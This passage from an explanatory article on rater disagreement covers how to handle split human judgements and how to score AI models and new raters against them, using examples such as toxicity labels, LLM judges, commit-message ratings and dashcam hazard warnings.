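| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
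| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups probably had similar private opinions about the tweets. The detailed guidelines must therefore have worked mainly by specifying which answer to give, regardless of those opinions. The short definition didn't help, perhaps because people filled its gaps with their own opinions.

A kappa of 0.78 is a good result for a company that wants moderators to apply its policy. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the policy and object to it. But the labels would be a poor way to estimate how many readers would find a tweet hateful.

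Researchers can compare the answers people give under the guidelines with their own opinions. They can also test trained raters on scenes unlike the training examples. If agreement on those scenes falls back to its level before training, raters have probably learned a set of answers rather than a better way of looking at roads.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The choice of remedy should depend on why people disagreed, which raters' reasons and a second round of ratings can help to show.

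| What researchers find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People imagined different facts | Add context |
| People understood the question differently | Rewrite the question |
| People change their answers when they rate the scene again | Add raters, or average repeated ratings |
| People agree about the facts and the question, and repeat their answers | Keep the distribution |

*Judgment Sieve* tested a simpler version of this idea on 50 online comments that people rated for toxicity. It treated wide ranges of acceptable ratings as ambiguity and ranges that hardly overlapped as disagreement. New raters then saw either more context (the comment being replied to) or guidelines that other people had written after discussing their disagreements.

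Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth. Each tenth was only five comments, and items with extreme scores usually get less extreme scores when they are rated again. That can't easily explain the whole effect, though, because swapping the remedies produced no significant improvement on the same comments.

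Adding context to every comment slightly increased disagreement overall. The researchers suggest that context clarified the situation but exposed different ideas of what "toxic" means. They recommend addressing ambiguity first in most cases, because discussion often fails when people lack the information to settle the matter. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each item reduced average ambiguity and disagreement, but the reductions weren't statistically significant.

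When raters have seen very little of an event, an obvious remedy is to give them more context. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged whether automatic emergency braking had been justified. They saw only an overhead replay with the vehicles drawn as boxes, and all three gave the same rating for just over two-thirds of the activations. The paper suggests that video from the driver's viewpoint could improve agreement, which seems likely but still needs testing.

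If the question causes the disagreement, researchers can split it into parts. For the pedestrian, they could ask how many of 1,000 such people would step out, how badly a collision would injure them, and whether the driver should slow down. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* proposes replacing the choice between "offensive" and "hateful" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. This would reduce some splits to smaller differences, such as between a 3 and a 4. It wouldn't help a moderator decide whether to delete the post, because someone would still need to choose the minimum score for deletion.

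Adding raters is the right way to deal with inconsistent answers and with uncertainty about how the public is split. If ten people are evenly divided about the pedestrian, the true share who would answer 4 could easily be 30% or 70%. A hundred new raters would narrow that range considerably.

If those hundred people have all the relevant context and a clear question and still split evenly between 2 and 4, the standard should record the split, along with each person's answers. If a driving school needs a single answer for its exam, it can count the scene as a 4, but it should label that answer as its own policy and keep the ratings beside it.

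## How should a machine or a new rater be scored against people who disagree?

Suppose a driving school tests a trainee examiner against all ten ratings of the pedestrian scene, five 2s and five 4s. The trainee answers 3, the panel's average. The trainee's mark depends on how the school scores one answer against ten ratings. An AI model's mark would depend on the same choice.

### Four ways to score one scene

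The table shows four scores for each of four hypothetical machines that rate the pedestrian scene many times. Lower is better in every column.

| Machine's answers | Squared distance from the panel's mean | Surprise (bits) | Share of answers that would have to change | Average points to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | Infinite | 100% | 1.0 |
| Always 4 | 1 | Infinite | 50% | 1.0 |
| Half 2s, half 4s | 1 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
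| All five ratings equally often | 2 | 2.3 | 60% | 0.6 |

Gupta and colleagues used squared distance for the YouTube videos. On this measure, the machine that always answers 3 gets a perfect score, while the machine that reproduces the panel's split scores no better than one that reproduces only half the panel's ratings.

Surprise depends on the probability that the machine gave to each rating. If p is the share of the panel that chose a rating and q is the machine's probability for it, then

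surprise = −Sum of p × log₂(q) over the ratings

The lowest possible value is the panel's own entropy, which is 1 bit here. Subtracting this entropy from the score gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The machine that always answers 3 gets an infinite penalty because it gave no probability to the answers people chose. If it put 96% on 3 and 1% on each of the other ratings, its surprise would be 6.6 bits, far worse than the 2.3 bits for spreading its probability evenly.

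The last two columns measure the distance between the machine's distribution and the panel's. One measure is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match, which treats a 1 and a 3 as equally far from a 4. The other is how far the answers would have to move, which takes the distance between ratings into account. It gives "always 3" and "always 4" the same score, because every "always 3" answer would have to move by one point and half of the "always 4" answers would have to move by two.

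A car may need a single risk rating to choose its speed, but a taxi company needs the distribution of ratings to predict how its passengers will react.

Small panels limit what any of these scores can show. Ten ratings give only a rough idea of how the public is split, so even a machine that predicted the true split exactly would get less than a perfect score. A second panel of ten would differ from the first by even more on average, so that machine would usually score better than the second panel. A second panel is still the right human comparison for a distribution, because a single rating from one person can't show a split.

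### Why it is easy to beat individuals at matching the average

In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) had an early image-reading model rate the 210 German traffic photographs that de Winter and colleagues had used. They showed the model four photographs at a time, asked it 24 differently worded questions about such things as risk, stress and comfort, and combined the answers into one score per photograph.

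This score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating. Adding the three measurements from the earlier study's computer model raised the correlation to 0.83, compared with 0.41 for a typical participant's ratings. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the machine judged risk twice as well as a person.

But the machine's score used the average of more than 400 answers per photograph, while each person's used a single answer. Averaging improves people's scores too. If two typical participants' ratings have a correlation of 0.17, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of about eight people would have a correlation of 0.78 with a large panel's average, and the average of about 11 would have a correlation of 0.83. GPT-4V with its extra information was therefore about as good as a small panel at predicting a large one, which is useful but much less impressive than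 beating nearly every individual.

But averaging alone wasn't enough. When GPT-4V rated one photograph at a time, it answered "20" out of 100 in 73.7% of cases, and the average of 211 answers per photograph correlated at only 0.38 with the human average, apparently because it had no other photographs for comparison.

Newer models have done about as well on a related task. Alam and Bazilinskyy compared models' confidence scores for images in a study of automated cars with ratings from 1,438 people. Gemma3:27B had the highest correlation, 0.85, when models assessed each image separately, and ChatGPT-4o had the highest, 0.81, when they could remember earlier images. The images and question differed from those used with GPT-4V, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since then.

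A machine that predicts the average rating well will also reproduce that average's errors. A machine that perfectly copied the average ratings in Watts and Quimby's British road study would have outscored every driver and still matched the accident record poorly.

Machine raters also tend to vary less than people. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of ratings for the same item averaged 0.61 for machine raters and 1.00 for people. An organisation that replaced a human panel with machines like these would see about 40% less spread, and some scenarios that divide people would look uncontroversial. A machine could still predict the human average well, since the average doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are.

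### When a rater thinks two answers are right

All these scores treat a person's one recorded answer as the only one they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, or the instructions may not say what "toxic" covers. A careful rater could then consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but most rating tasks make them choose one.

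The alternative is to ask for every answer that could reasonably apply, which the researchers call a response set. An invented example shows why this matters. A company wants to remove a post if at least half of raters consider "yes, it is toxic" a reasonable answer. It tests two machines by asking each the question many times:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "yes" when forced to choose | Considers "yes" reasonable |
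|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Machine A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Machine B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 45% |

When forced to choose, people who think both answers are reasonable pick each one half the time, while machine A always picks "no". Machine B therefore matches people's forced choices exactly and machine A is 15 points off, so the company would choose B. But according to people's response sets, the post should be removed, and machine A would remove it while B would leave it up.

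Forced choices alone can't reveal this problem. The people in the table would give the same forced answers as a panel in which 45% think only "yes" is reasonable and 55% think only "no" is. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets only if raters have instructions for when more than one answer fits, such as to choose a "maybe" option reserved for that case.

They then tested how much this could affect the choice of a machine judge, using nine AI models and 11 rating tasks that covered qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the worst case, the judge that the standard method selected performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, gives an example from the toxicity task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small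 was the best at reproducing people's decisions about which comments to filter out. Claude was 30% worse at this.

The 31% figure depends on a simulation. The existing collections recorded only one answer per person, so the researchers had to assume which other answers people would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who gave the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and kept that chance the same for every item in a task. They took the range of chances from the machines, which they could ask in both formats. The estimates differed a lot between machines, from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The 31% is therefore a fair warning about how badly standard testing can go wrong, but the study doesn't establish how often it does with real people.

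Estimating the link between the two formats from just 100 items with both kinds of answer worked almost as well as having complete information. If researchers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution usually did best, and it was nearly as good as their own method until the chance that a forced choice hid a second answer reached 0.2 or 0.3.

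This approach works for scales with a fixed set of answers, so it would suit a five-level risk scale but not a slider from 0 to 100. For a slider, researchers could ask each person for a range of acceptable answers, as in *Judgment Sieve*, and count how many of those ranges include the new rater's answer.

### A human baseline that gets the same advantages

Researchers often ask whether a machine agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This usually gives the machine an easier target, because it is compared with the group's average while people are compared with each other. For the traffic photographs, agreement was 0.41 between a typical participant and the group's average, but only 0.17 between participants. A machine that matched the average only as well as a typical participant did would therefore seem to agree with people more than twice as well as they agree with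 one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* corrects for this with a matched baseline. The researchers leave out each rater in turn, compare that rater's answers with the median of the others' ratings, and calculate a single alpha from all the pairs. Humans are then compared with almost the same target as the machine, except that the median used for them comes from one fewer rater.

One of their three collections contains 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to code. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained the reason for a change. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for three comparisons:

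| Human ratings of the message | Messages | People with one another | One person with the rest | GPT-4 with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All six the same | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point apart at most | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two or more points apart | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Overall, GPT-4 seems to score higher than people (0.75 against 0.69), but it scores slightly lower once people are scored against a matched target. On the messages that divided people most, its lead shrinks from about 0.24 to 0.06, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

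This table reports results by band of human agreement, which is useful because an overall figure can hide poor performance on the clear cases. GPT-4 disagreed with people fairly often even when all six had given the same rating. Alpha should not be compared across bands, however, because it depends on how varied the messages in each band are.

### Choosing disputed items favours the newcomer

Even the matched baseline isn't fair within a band, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the items and to measure agreement. Suppose two people rate a scene 2 and 4, and someone files it under "disputed" because their ratings are two points apart. A third rater who picks a number from 1 to 5 at random, without looking at the scene, will be 1.4 points from each of them on average. The third rater therefore appears to agree with the first two more than they agree with each other.

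The same effect puts a newcomer at a disadvantage on unanimous items. The six people got a perfect 1.00 on the 85 messages because those were the ones they had all agreed on. A seventh person would almost certainly have disagreed with them about some, so GPT-4's 0.58 looks worse than it should.

To measure this effect, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested a human in place of the machine. Three people had rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code. The researchers treated one rater as the "judge" and used the other two to pick out the disputed descriptions. On whether the content was adequate, the human judge seemed to beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Since a human rater got a bigger lead than the model, a lead on disputed items is not evidence of superhuman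 judgement.

With at least six raters, a better solution is to have three of them sort the items into bands and use the other three's ratings for the comparison. When the researchers did this for the most disputed commit messages, using all 20 possible ways to divide the six raters, GPT-4's average lead fell to 0.03.

People scored higher overall than the original machine judges in all nine comparisons across the three collections, although the difference for code readability could be due to chance. More recent models didn't consistently do better. On the reasons for code changes, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below both GPT-4 and the matched baseline of 0.78. Two systems that combined the judgements of several AI agents matched people on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against a baseline of 0.40. All these ratings concern software quality, so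 the scores don't carry over to risk, but the statistical problems apply to any panel.

One proposed scale for ranking machines by a single number sets random answers at 0 and human agreement at 1. It compares the machine with individual raters instead of a pooled label, and gives more weight to items on which people agree. In ratings of how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, the most disputed half of the messages got only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for ranking machines, but it would be a bad way to test whether a machine can predict when people will disagree.

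### One, two or three people must agree

A warning system for drivers has to decide when to warn, so scoring it requires knowing when people would have warned. In the dashcam study by Vasileva, all three raters agreed on whether to warn in 72.8% of the five-second windows of video. Krippendorff's alpha for their five-level risk ratings was 0.75, higher than in most of the risk studies described earlier.

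Nevertheless, the results depend heavily on how many raters must warn at the same moment before it counts as a human warning:

| Raters who must warn | Accident clips with a warning before the marked start of the hazard | Accident clips with no warning before the accident | Hazard-free clips with an early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 52% | 3% | 20% |
| At least two | 29% | 9% | 10% |
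| All three | 14% | 29% | 7% |

If only one or two of the three raters have to warn, warnings are clearly more common before the marked start of a hazard than on hazard-free clips, by 32 and 19 percentage points respectively. If all three have to warn, the difference is 8 points and could be due to chance. Someone who required unanimity could therefore not show one of the study's main findings, that people notice hazards before the marked start.

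The choice would also change a machine's score. A machine that never warned would be right on 29% of the accident clips if the standard called for a warning only when all three people warned, but on only 3% if one person's warning was enough.

Vasileva avoids part of this problem by using the risk ratings. Each clip earns a point if the rating is higher half a second after the marked start of the hazard than one second before it, and half a point if the two ratings are equal. Guessing would score 0.50 on average. The three people scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77, an average of 0.73, and six current AI models scored less:

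| Model | Score | Gap to the average person | People who clearly did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 0.06 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 0.06 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |

This comparison is fairly well matched, because each model and each person gave one answer per window. Averaging the three people's ratings first removes some of their individual errors, which raises the human score to 0.82 and widens the models' gaps to between 0.15 and 0.27.

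With so few raters, the result for GPT-6 Astra depends on who they are. It did as well as the weakest rater. Without that person, its gap to the raters' average would be 0.09. Without the strongest rater, the gap would be 0.04, which is small enough to be due to chance. The other four models are behind no matter which rater is left out.

A single score also doesn't show whether a model warns too often or too rarely. One second before the marked start, people warned on 25% of clips, Claude Opus 5.5 on 57% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 47%. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84%, Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 59% and Nemotron on 19%. Changing the warning threshold might correct a model that warns too often or too rarely, but the low scores in the table show that most of the models also had trouble detecting when the danger rose.

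### Testing a warning without an agreed answer

Another way to test a machine is to remove the danger and see whether its warning disappears. This doesn't require people to agree on exactly when a warning was due. Vasileva used an AI video editor to erase the road user involved in each of 207 accidents. In another copy of each video, the editor changed that road user's colour instead, as a control.

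The editor erased the road user in 81 of 100 randomly sampled clips. On those 81, GPT-6 Astra's warning rate half a second before the accident was 76.5 percentage points lower than on the recoloured versions. Nemotron's was only 17.3 points lower, partly because it seldom warned in the first place. No model's warning rate clearly dropped on the 19 clips where the erasure failed, which suggests that the models were responding to the road user and not to traces of editing.

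Some models still warned after the road user had been edited out of the clip. Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 25 of the 81 edited clips and GLM-5.3-Flash on 31. A new human observer, who hadn't seen the originals, warned on only six, including three that Claude also warned on and two that GLM did. Four of the observer's six warnings were about the camera car itself, which still swerved to avoid something no longer there, so a warning on an edited clip isn't always a false alarm.

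The observer also rated 20 unedited windows as a check, and agreed with the original panel on 19. But on ten of those, all three raters had warned just before an accident. Almost any attentive person would warn there too, so the check is good evidence that the observer was paying attention but only weak evidence that their threshold for warning was typical. A more cautious observer could have passed the check and still shared many more of the models' warnings. A test of whether a new rater is unusually strict or lenient has to include scenes that divided the panel.
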